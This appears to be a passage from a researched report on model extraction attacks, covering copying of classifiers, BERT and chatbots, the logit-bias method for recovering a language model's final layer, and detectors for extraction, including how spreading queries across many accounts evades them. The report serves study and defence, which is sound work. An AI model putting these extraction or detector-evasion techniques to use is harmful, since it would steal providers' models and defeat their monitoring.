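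An attacker with plenty of unlabelled images may need few answers from the target model. In a second experiment, the researchers used MixMatch, which trains the copy on the target's answers and on the copy's own guesses about unlabelled images. One target recognised house numbers (SVHN) with 97.4% accuracy, and the other recognised ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) with 95.8% accuracy. Each cell below gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

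| Dataset | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Target's answers only | 79.3% / 79.5% | 89.5% / 89.9% | 94.3% / 94.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.8% / 96.4% | 96.9% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Target's answers only | 53.4% / 53.6% | 73.5% / 74.0% | 86.5% / 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.0% / 88.8% | 90.6% / 91.4% | 93.3% / 94.0% |

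With MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 did without it. But those images were the target's own training images, which few real attackers would have.

More careful training can raise a copy's fidelity only so far, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. The researchers measured the effect of this chance by repeatedly training copies on the same answers about pictures of clothing. When both the starting weights and the order of examples differed from the target's, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Giving the copies the target's own starting weights and order of examples raised fidelity on ordinary test images only to 93.7%, because small variations in the processors' arithmetic were enough to change how training proceeded.

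The limit of about 93% is specific to that task, since fidelity was higher on house numbers. The gap between ordinary and unusual inputs matters more, because someone looking for the target's weak points will mostly use unusual inputs.

### Copying language models with nonsense

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that language models could be copied by querying them with random words, although random noise had failed for Papernot and colleagues. Developers adapted BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly, to particular tasks by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for four tasks to make their targets, then copied each one by fine-tuning another BERT on the target's answers.

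The researchers made some queries from random words and others from Wikipedia text. When a task needed a question about a passage, they built one from the passage's words, with a question word at the front and a question mark at the end. One question began "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan". They then evaluated the copies on the original tests, which contained normal language.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
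|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

The scores for finding answers in a passage are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct words from 0 to 100. The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Training a copy on random words failed altogether on that task.

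The attack worked nearly as well with far fewer queries. On film reviews, the copy scored 91.4% with the original number of Wikipedia queries and 89.6% with a tenth as many. Using ten times the original number brought no improvement. Hiding the probabilities also made little difference, since a copy trained on labels alone scored 91.3%. Withholding probabilities hampers attackers who solve for a model's weights, as Tramèr and colleagues did, much more than those who copy its behaviour.

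The copies did well on normal questions, but their answers to nonsense often differed from the target's. The copy trained on random words matched the target's answers to new random-word queries with an F1 score of only 50.5. The mismatch may be due as much to the targets as to the copies. Krishna and colleagues trained five targets that differed only in their random starting points. The five targets' answers matched one another with an F1 score of 90.4 on ordinary test questions but only 41.2 on random words, so many of a target's answers to nonsense depend on chance in its training. Copies learned more from the queries on which all five targets' answers agreed.

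The copy's performance depended heavily on the model it started from. Copies trained with Wikipedia text scored 89.2 on finding answers when they started from XLNet and 86.1 when they started from BERT, a weaker pretrained model. A network without such pretraining scored 58.9. It reached 79.5 when the researchers sent the target real questions, so it could learn the task, but not from nonsense. Much of the successful copies' ability therefore came from a public model that the attacker had downloaded for free.

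### The dispute over imitating chatbots

These targets each did one narrow task. A chatbot has to handle almost any request, and researchers disagreed about whether imitation could work there.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. In tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which impressed raters who did not check the content. Adding more imitation data helped less than starting from a better base model. Copying a single narrow ability worked better, in line with the results for BERT.

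Two papers from January 2025 provided evidence to the contrary. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model R1, most of them containing long reasoning traces. One student, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, solved 47%. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. Their student, also based on Qwen2.5, rose from 26.7% to 56.7% on the same competition, partly because they made it reason for longer before answering. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from eight correct answers to 17.

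The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments used different data and base models. ChatGPT's replies in 2023 mostly gave conclusions, while a reasoning trace also contains the intermediate steps, including failed attempts. The later student models were trained mainly on mathematics, coding and science, where answers can be checked, and they started from much stronger base models. The *s1* paper suggests that its base model's pretraining data already included plenty of reasoning, and that 1,000 examples taught the model to use the ability it had. If so, the paper supports the 2023 conclusion about base models while showing that imitation can bring out a great deal of ability.

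In both 2025 experiments, the teacher's traces were visible to the experimenters, because DeepSeek owned its teacher and Gemini's interface displayed the traces at the time. An outsider who receives only final answers or summaries is closer to the position of Gudibande and colleagues, but has much better base models to start from.

### The October 2026 benchmark

Comparing attacks had been difficult because every paper used different models, data and budgets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks*, tested six attacks on the same target, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each copy started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each attack had 1,000 queries and saw only the text of the target's responses. Most queries were real user requests, and the rest came from public question sets on subjects such as mathematics and science.

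Accuracy in the table is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity measures how similar the copy's replies are to the target's, where 1 means identical and 0 is about what unrelated texts would score. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full replies | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
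| Model Leeching | Only the answer taken from each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons between its own replies and the target's | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Pairs in which the target's reply counts as better than its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | A second network that tries to tell its replies from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Full replies to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

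SeqKD is the oldest and simplest method, yet none of the more elaborate ones clearly beat it. Model Leeching kept the target's abilities but lost its writing style, the reverse of what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. GAD scored highest on school mathematics, at 86.05%, but only 35.10% on a multiple-choice general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. More than half of the four-word sequences in GAD's replies were repeats.

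The benchmark omits an important figure, the student's score before any copying. Results for different query budgets suggest that it was already high. SeqKD's average was 60.70% with 100 queries and 60.54% with 10,000, while its fidelity fell from 0.343 to 0.139. The best average among these Llama copies, 61.68%, came from Model Leeching with only 100 queries. If the target's answers had supplied most of the ability, using a hundred times as many should have raised the average noticeably. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing copying methods than for measuring how much a student gains from copying.

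The researchers also tested ten defences, this time with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the target and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. Three of the defences change the target's replies so that students learn less from them. ADS produced the largest drop, lowering the QEDKS copy's accuracy from 63.34% to 59.83%, but it lowered the SeqKD copy's accuracy by less than a percentage point and slightly raised the SODA copy's. Another defence, Trace Rewriting, lowered the accuracy of all three copies by less than one percentage point each.

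The other seven try to detect copying, either while it happens or afterwards:

- Of three traffic detectors, two flagged every batch of QEDKS queries. On SeqKD's ordinary-looking queries, none flagged more than 5% of batches. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, had reported that one of these detectors caught all pure attack traffic, but it examined 1,500 queries at a time, against 50 in the benchmark.
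- Three watermarks, hidden signals in the replies that a copy should inherit, seldom left clear evidence. One test gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS copy, which would normally be overwhelming, but the value was almost the same for a copy trained on unmarked replies.
- The last defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the target's. It ranked a real copy above a control model in only two of 12 pairings, when chance would give six. The highest score went to a smaller Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had trained itself, which is hardly an unrelated control.

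In two adaptive attacks, the attacker automatically reworded the protected replies before training on them. Copies trained without rewording had accuracies of 56% to 60%, compared with about 56% to 57% after the milder rewording and 49% to 51% after the stronger one. Fidelity fell in every case. Both methods weakened the evidence from one watermark, but that watermark was barely detectable even without rewording, so the result provides little evidence on whether rewording would defeat one that worked.

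### Limits of laboratory designs

In several of these experiments, researchers gave the attacker generous access and resources. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* lists the assumptions behind the Knockoff Nets attack: every query returns the full set of probabilities, the attacker has unlimited memory and computing power, and suitable pretrained networks are publicly available. Laboratory targets also don't close accounts or limit the number of queries. Surveys of practitioners offer some evidence on whether real attackers have such favorable conditions.

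Experiments can also understate the danger. Liu, Zhao and colleagues stopped at 10,000 queries and trained only small sets of weights added to each student. A company with a large budget could send millions of queries and retrain the whole student. The researchers deliberately attacked only open models, not commercial services, so their results cannot show how well the same attacks would work against the strongest models of 2026.

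A laboratory experiment, however well designed, cannot show how much of a particular rival's ability came from copying. That would require training the rival's model twice, once with the target's answers and once without, and keeping everything else the same. Jagielski and colleagues could make such a comparison because they had two sets of labels for the same photographs. Outsiders cannot do so for a commercial rival because they do not have its training data or earlier versions. A complete log of the rival's queries would not be enough either, since Krishna and colleagues got copies of very different quality from the same kind of queries by changing only the student model.

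## Researchers' tests on commercial services and shipped products

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested Amazon's and BigML's services by attacking models they had trained themselves. Later researchers copied models that companies had built and offered to the public, or unpacked models from software on customers' devices.

### Copying translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied Google's Nepali-to-English system and the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and the translation company Systran. The services returned translations without probabilities, so the researchers could train their copies only on text.

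The researchers first tested the attack on their own model, which translated German talks into English. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translator's version. The target scored 34.6, and a copy with the same architecture, trained on the target's translations of the same sentences, scored 34.4. Another copy, with a different architecture and trained on European Parliament proceedings instead of talks, scored 33.8 but needed three times as much data. An outsider who knows neither the architecture nor the training data can therefore make a copy of nearly the same quality, but needs more queries to do it.

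For the German copies, the researchers sent the commercial services about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection of news and other text. They estimated that obtaining this data could cost as little as $10. The table gives BLEU scores on news and on talks; the talks differed more from the sentences they had sent.

| Test | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
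| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Talks | Original | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies trailed the originals by at most 0.5 points on news and 0.9 on talks. These results overstate the value of copying, because the public collection also contains human translations of the same sentences. A competitor could have trained a German system on those translations without querying any service.

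The Nepali result is stronger evidence, because good public translations into English were scarce. Google's system scored 22.1, the best public system scored 15.1, and a copy trained on Google's translations of about two million Nepali sentences scored 22.0. This copy learned its ability from Google's translations, whereas the copies of BERT described earlier owed much of theirs to a public pretrained model.

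Wallace and colleagues also used the copies to search for small changes to a sentence that would cause mistakes, then sent the altered sentences to the real services. When they changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to 102°F, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C (about 72°F). They also found a nonsensical phrase that made Bing leave out everything after it. These attacks worked in April 2020. They confirm on commercial translation systems what Papernot and colleagues had found with MetaMind's digit classifier, that inputs designed to fool a copy can also fool the original.

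### Why a language model's answers reveal its last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from commercial language models, whereas a copied translation model behaves like the original but has different weights. Their attack directly targets a network's last layer, which is linear. Earlier attacks of this kind started at the first layer and worked forwards.

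A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, and the last layer turns this list into one logit for every token that could come next:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits, and W is a matrix of weights with one row per token. The list of logits is much longer than the hidden vector. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers and the list of logits has 32,000, one for each token.

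A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters. An outsider sends it three prompts and, for now, receives every logit for each one.

| Token | Row of W (unknown to the outsider) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "a" | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "cat" | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "dog" | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

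The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), so the logit for "cat" on the first prompt is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The outsider does not know these vectors, but can see that each number in the last column is the prompt 2 number minus the prompt 1 number. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns, because the model calculates all four logits from only two numbers. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the other chosen columns. Here the rank is 2, so h is 2. With a real model, the outsider keeps adding prompts until the rank stops growing.

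Rounding errors disrupt exact patterns like this one, so Carlini and colleagues calculated singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. For the three columns above, they are 8.9, 4.0 and 0. If rounding had turned the last 5 into 5.01, the third value would be about 0.002, more than a thousand times smaller than the second. The outsider therefore finds the largest drop between consecutive singular values and counts the values before it.

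The same columns reveal W up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G. The first two columns, placed side by side, equal W · G, where G is the two-by-two matrix of the first two hidden vectors. The outsider cannot separate W from G, because a model with W · G as its last layer and earlier layers adjusted to match would give the same answers. The researchers proved that no set of queries can determine W exactly for the usual kinds of transformer.

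The researchers checked the method on six open models, whose true weights they could look up. For five of them, the measured size was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because at its usual precision that model effectively used only 757 of its 768 dimensions. With the best-fitting matrix G, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly chosen weights.

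### Getting the logits from a commercial service

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the service adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use this setting to ban or encourage particular words.

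Together, the two features let a customer recover every token's log probability. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the top five, where the customer can read its log probability and correct for the bias, then repeat the process for other tokens. Probabilities show only the differences between logits, so the researchers compared every token with a fixed reference token. The rank argument still holds. If "the" is the reference in the toy example, the last column becomes 0, −3, −1 and 3, which is still the second column minus the first.

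Even a much more restricted API, such as one that reports only the top token's probability and allows a bias of either 0 or −1, would leak the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 50%, and the customer wants to learn the probability of another token, which is 10%. Applying a bias of −1 to that token divides its share by e, from 10% to 3.7%. The shares now add up to 93.7%, so the top token's probability rises to 53.4%. The customer can calculate the 10% from this rise, though in practice rounding makes the result less precise.

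The researchers tested five OpenAI models available on January 1, 2024. Finding a model's hidden dimension, h, costs less than recovering the whole layer because it needs only slightly more than h logits per prompt, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
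| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that uses API queries to find a model's hidden dimension, or internal width, and then recover the weights of its final layer. The researchers found the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. They recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. To keep the other three models' weights secure, they only estimated the cost of recovering those layers. The queries were cheap, but finding the hidden dimension took up to two million of them for ada and up to 40 million for each of the GPT-3.5 models.

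The researchers obtained these figures with OpenAI's advance permission, and they chose these five models because they had no permission to test any other production models. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. They deleted the extracted data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

The last layer of the LLaMA example has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion, roughly 0.4%. The method can't recover the layer before it, because the rank argument works only for linear steps and the rest of a transformer is not linear. The size of the hidden vector hints at the size of the whole model, since wider models usually have more parameters. The researchers could also tell from ada's and babbage's outputs which of two common methods the models used to rescale their internal signals.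 They saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer. The result matters mainly because it shows that a customer could extract precise weights from a commercial transformer, which most researchers, including this team, had thought impractical.

### How the companies responded

The researchers first had the idea in 2020, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The researchers then published. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable to this attack.

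OpenAI kept both logit bias and log probabilities but stopped the bias from changing the reported probabilities. A customer noticed the change in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, and found that the bias still influenced which words the model chose. The customer had been using the two features together for a legitimate purpose and asked for a workaround.

Separating the features made the attack require more queries but didn't prevent it. An outsider can raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top one. The best method of this type took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method that reads log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues also proposed making the model appear wider than it is by adding meaningless directions to its last layer. They made GPT-2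 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

### An independent discovery

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They measured a later version of GPT-3.5 in February 2024, before OpenAI's change. The same query could return slightly different probabilities, which they attributed to several copies of the model running on different hardware. They could tell which copy had answered from the gap between the two most likely tokens, so they sorted the answers by copy before combining them.

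"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" (2024) estimated the embedding size of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 full sets of next-token probabilities, collected for less than $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested an embedding size in that range. The researchers nevertheless guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the estimate larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference.

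The measurement supports an upper limit better than it supports 4,096. OpenAI's babbage-002, at 1,536, and two of the four LLaMA models have sizes that are not powers of two. From 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues inferred a model of around seven billion parameters, but cautioned that the total could be much higher if only part of the network was active for each token. Neither paper gives outsiders a verified size for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had not confirmed Finlayson's estimate and Carlini's team could not publish the confirmed size.

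The groups also disagreed about whether providers needed to respond. Carlini's team treated its finding as a vulnerability, disclosed it privately and recommended defences. Finlayson's team thought that the benefits to customers outweighed the harm to providers and that companies did not need to change their APIs. They argued that knowing the size of the hidden vector would not improve a competitor's model. Customers, however, could use the method to check what they were buying. The set of logit lists that a model can produce differs between models, and even between stages of training. If that set changes, the provider has altered the last layer, perhaps without telling anyone. If only the answers change, the provider has altered something else, such as a hidden instruction added to every prompt.

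The same finding could also help someone copy a model. Once they know the set for a model like GPT-3.5, they need about 800 queries instead of about 20,000 to reconstruct the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens for a new prompt. These full probabilities are useful for distillation. The researchers play down this risk, arguing that such copying was already a known threat and that their method only makes it more efficient.

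Neither paper reports that an attacker used the weakness. But two groups found it independently, and Carlini's team thought malicious actors were likely to find it too.

### What current services expose

Customers of the newest models can no longer get much of the information that both methods need. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, still described log probabilities and logit bias in November 2026 but warned that support varies by model, especially for the newer reasoning models. An OpenAI help page offers logit bias only on "supported" models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the GPT-5 series error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another developer traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models hosted on Microsoft's cloud do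 not accept a logit bias either, which also rules out the slower method that works without log probabilities.

OpenAI announced shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for the GPT-3.5 version that Carlini's team attacked through the chat interface, and October 23 for the one that Finlayson's team measured.

In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented log probabilities as a new official feature of Gemini on Google's cloud platform. In 2026, customers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* complained that the feature had suddenly stopped working. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3 series models intentionally no longer return log probabilities.

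The error message and the forum reply contain no reason for the restrictions, so the restrictions are not evidence that either company was responding to an attack. They block the known ways of measuring the last layer of the affected models, but they don't prevent anyone from training a student model on the text of the models' replies, as Wallace's team did with translations.

### An email filter that revealed its scores

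In a 2019 project named Proof Pudding, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied the classifier in an email filter sold by Proofpoint, a security company. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. These scores looked harmless but could help an attacker. Pearce and Landers collected them, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered a message's score.

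The scores gave them far more information than the pass-or-block answers that Lowd and Meek had assumed. An attacker could use the copy to write malicious emails that were more likely to get good scores.

The US National Vulnerability Database lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634. Vendors and customers use CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for security flaws, to track what needs fixing. Model copying rarely receives one. The entry describes what an attacker could do with a copied classifier and does not record an attack on any customer.

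### Taking software apart

Other researchers have worked directly on the software that contains a model. Cylance's antivirus software ran on customers' computers and used machine learning to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reverse-engineered the software to see how it calculated its verdicts. They found that a second mechanism could override the model's score for files that resembled certain trusted programs, including a video game. They then added text from the game to malicious files without changing what the files did. The software accepted all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

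Researchers studying how Cylance's model reached its decisions found a weakness in the rules around it, without needing to build a copy of the model. The weakness had little to do with the quality of the model's weights. Cylance disputed the researchers' description of a "universal bypass", saying that the problem affected one component under certain circumstances, and issued a fix.

Apple's NeuralHash is an example of a complete model that was extracted from a shipped product. This neural network reduces a picture to a short fingerprint meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use it to compare photos headed for its iCloud storage service with known images of child sexual abuse. Later that month, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the network already present in Apple's released operating systems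 and published instructions for converting it to a standard format, which let anyone run it on an ordinary computer.

Within about a day, other people had used the extracted network to produce two different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker might use such pairs to make innocent photos trigger a match. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that its servers would check any matches with a second, private algorithm before a person reviewed them. Apple postponed the plan in September after widespread criticism over privacy, and abandoned it in December 2022. The extraction was one episode in that dispute and can't be credited with ending the plan, because critics objected mainly to the scanning of people's photos.

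### Unprotected models in phone apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how common it is for Android apps to contain models that outsiders can take. They collected 46,753 popular or recently updated apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, with nearly three quarters coming from the Chinese stores. A program searched each app for machine-learning software and for files that looked like models, and found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone.

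The program checked whether each model file was encrypted by measuring its entropy, the unpredictability of its contents on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data looks random and scores almost exactly 8, while ordinary model files in the sample mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, had no encrypted models. Anyone who downloaded one of these apps could copy the weights from its files. Some developers had disguised the descriptions inside their models, but the researchers did not count this as protection because a thief could still use the model.

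Encryption often failed too. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so a readable copy exists in the phone's memory while the app is running. The researchers ran apps with encrypted models and looked for the decrypted copies, deliberately using simple techniques, and reported a 66% success rate. The 18 distinct models they recovered affected 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, because many developers use the same ready-made models from suppliers such as SenseTime and Face++.

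The recovered models were used for tasks such as recognising faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware. Some performed liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a real person instead of a photograph. An attacker with the weights of such a model might find a way past an app's identity check. Sun and colleagues estimated that a leaked model could cost its owner up to millions of dollars in lost investment and sales, depending on the model and the app's revenue.

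The count of 1,468 is probably too low. When the researchers tested the program on apps whose contents they already knew, it missed 30 of the 219 that used machine learning and wrongly flagged none of the 219 that did not. In a sample of 100 apps it had flagged in the full collection, three were mistakes. The percentages describe apps on sale around 2020, and developers may have changed their habits since.

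The measurements show that people with ordinary skills could take a large share of these models, but not how many people had done so. An attacker can unpack an app on a private phone without sending the app's owner any queries, so the owner has no unusual traffic to notice.

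## How an owner can detect copying and prove it

Unlike the developer of a phone app, an owner who runs a model on a server can log every query. The owner may be able to tell from the logs that someone is copying the model now. The logs are less useful for showing that a particular rival's model came from it, because the owner cannot see what customers do with the answers. To show that, the owner has to examine the rival's model.

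### Comparing queries with normal use

A single query rarely reveals copying. A question about a drug's side effects could come from a nurse or from someone copying the model to build a medical chatbot, so detectors analyze many queries together.

*PRADA* (2018), an early detector for image classifiers, measures the distance between each new image a customer sends and the most similar image that customer sent before. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. They usually do not when an attacker generates images by making small changes to earlier ones, and the detector then raises an alarm.

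In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues compare whole batches of text queries. Their detector turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares a batch of 1,500 queries with past queries that the owner trusts, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

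MMD² = S<sub>batch</sub> + S<sub>trusted</sub> − 2 · S<sub>between</sub>

Each S is an average similarity between 0 and 1, measured among the queries in the batch, among the trusted queries, or between the two groups. Suppose trusted queries average 0.2 among themselves. An attacker's queries all concern one subject, so they average 0.5 among themselves but only 0.1 with the trusted queries. The attacker's batch scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, while a normal batch scores about zero. If attack queries make up only part of a batch, the score falls with the square of their share. At 5%, it would be 0.05² × 0.5, or about 0.001, which chance differences between normal batches can easily hide.

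The researchers set the alarm threshold by repeatedly comparing normal batches with each other, so the owner needs no examples of attacks. They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack and normal queries.

| Attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector needs large batches of queries to work well. In a further test on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of batches with 5% attack queries when it examined 1,500 queries at a time, but only 1.2% when it examined 100. This limits its use, because many customers never send 1,500 queries.

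The test conditions also made detection easier. Most of the normal queries came from datasets for one task, such as judging film reviews, and queries built from Wikipedia text stand out more among film reviews than they would in a general chatbot's traffic. The owner also needs a history of queries that contains no attacks. When 5% of the supposedly trusted queries came from attackers, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal batches. Older methods did worse on text. PRADA in its original form flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers.

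### When an attacker uses many accounts

A detector that examines each account separately can miss an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this by running PRADA against an attack of 2,500 queries on a classifier of handwritten digits. With one account, PRADA caught 46.2% of the attack queries with no false alarms. When 400 accounts sent 2,500 queries between them, PRADA caught none, because each account sent only six or seven, too few for the statistical test to run.

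Pooling all the accounts raised the figure to 83.1%, again without false alarms. But when attack queries made up about 1% of the pooled traffic, about 1% of the alarms were correct, no better than picking queries at random.

An owner can look for groups of accounts that depart from normal use in the same way. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this by adding simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chatbot conversations. On 17 weeks of data held out for a final test, the most reliable version caught every campaign that sent maths problems from a public dataset. It raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, methods that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns.

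However, the campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each of these tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught enough campaigns without too many false alarms. Innocent customers running a standard maths benchmark from three or ten accounts also set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as copying did.

Better software cannot fully solve the problem of innocent queries that look like an extraction campaign. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some innocent group sends queries that look exactly like a campaign's. If the owner tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, a detector that relies only on the queries can catch at most α/π of such campaigns. If π is 10% and α is 1%, it can catch at most one in ten.

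### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when copiers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to a copying campaign, and its detector catches 99% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 495 campaign accounts and 9,995 others, so under 5% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

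The general formula is

share guilty = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of accounts in the campaign, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few guilty accounts. The table keeps the detection rate at 99%.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.7% |
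| 0.3% | about 3,000 | 14.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 33.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 83.2% |

Liu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.3% for normal batches. If the same rate applied to accounts, about six in seven flagged accounts would still be innocent. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and such an alarm falls well short of that standard.

### Evidence that links accounts

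An owner can improve these odds by looking for signs that one operator controls several flagged accounts. Suppose 60% of the guilty accounts share a payment card with another flagged account, but only 0.1% of the innocent ones do. Keeping only the accounts with shared cards leaves 297 guilty and about 10 innocent, so 97% are guilty. This misses 198 guilty accounts, but the owner can now look for other accounts connected to the 297.

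The calculation depends on the two kinds of evidence having different causes of error. An innocent company that tests models from several accounts may pay for all of them with one card, and its benchmark queries may also look like copying. If 5% of the innocent flagged accounts shared cards for such reasons, about 500 innocent accounts would remain, and only 37% of the linked accounts would be guilty.

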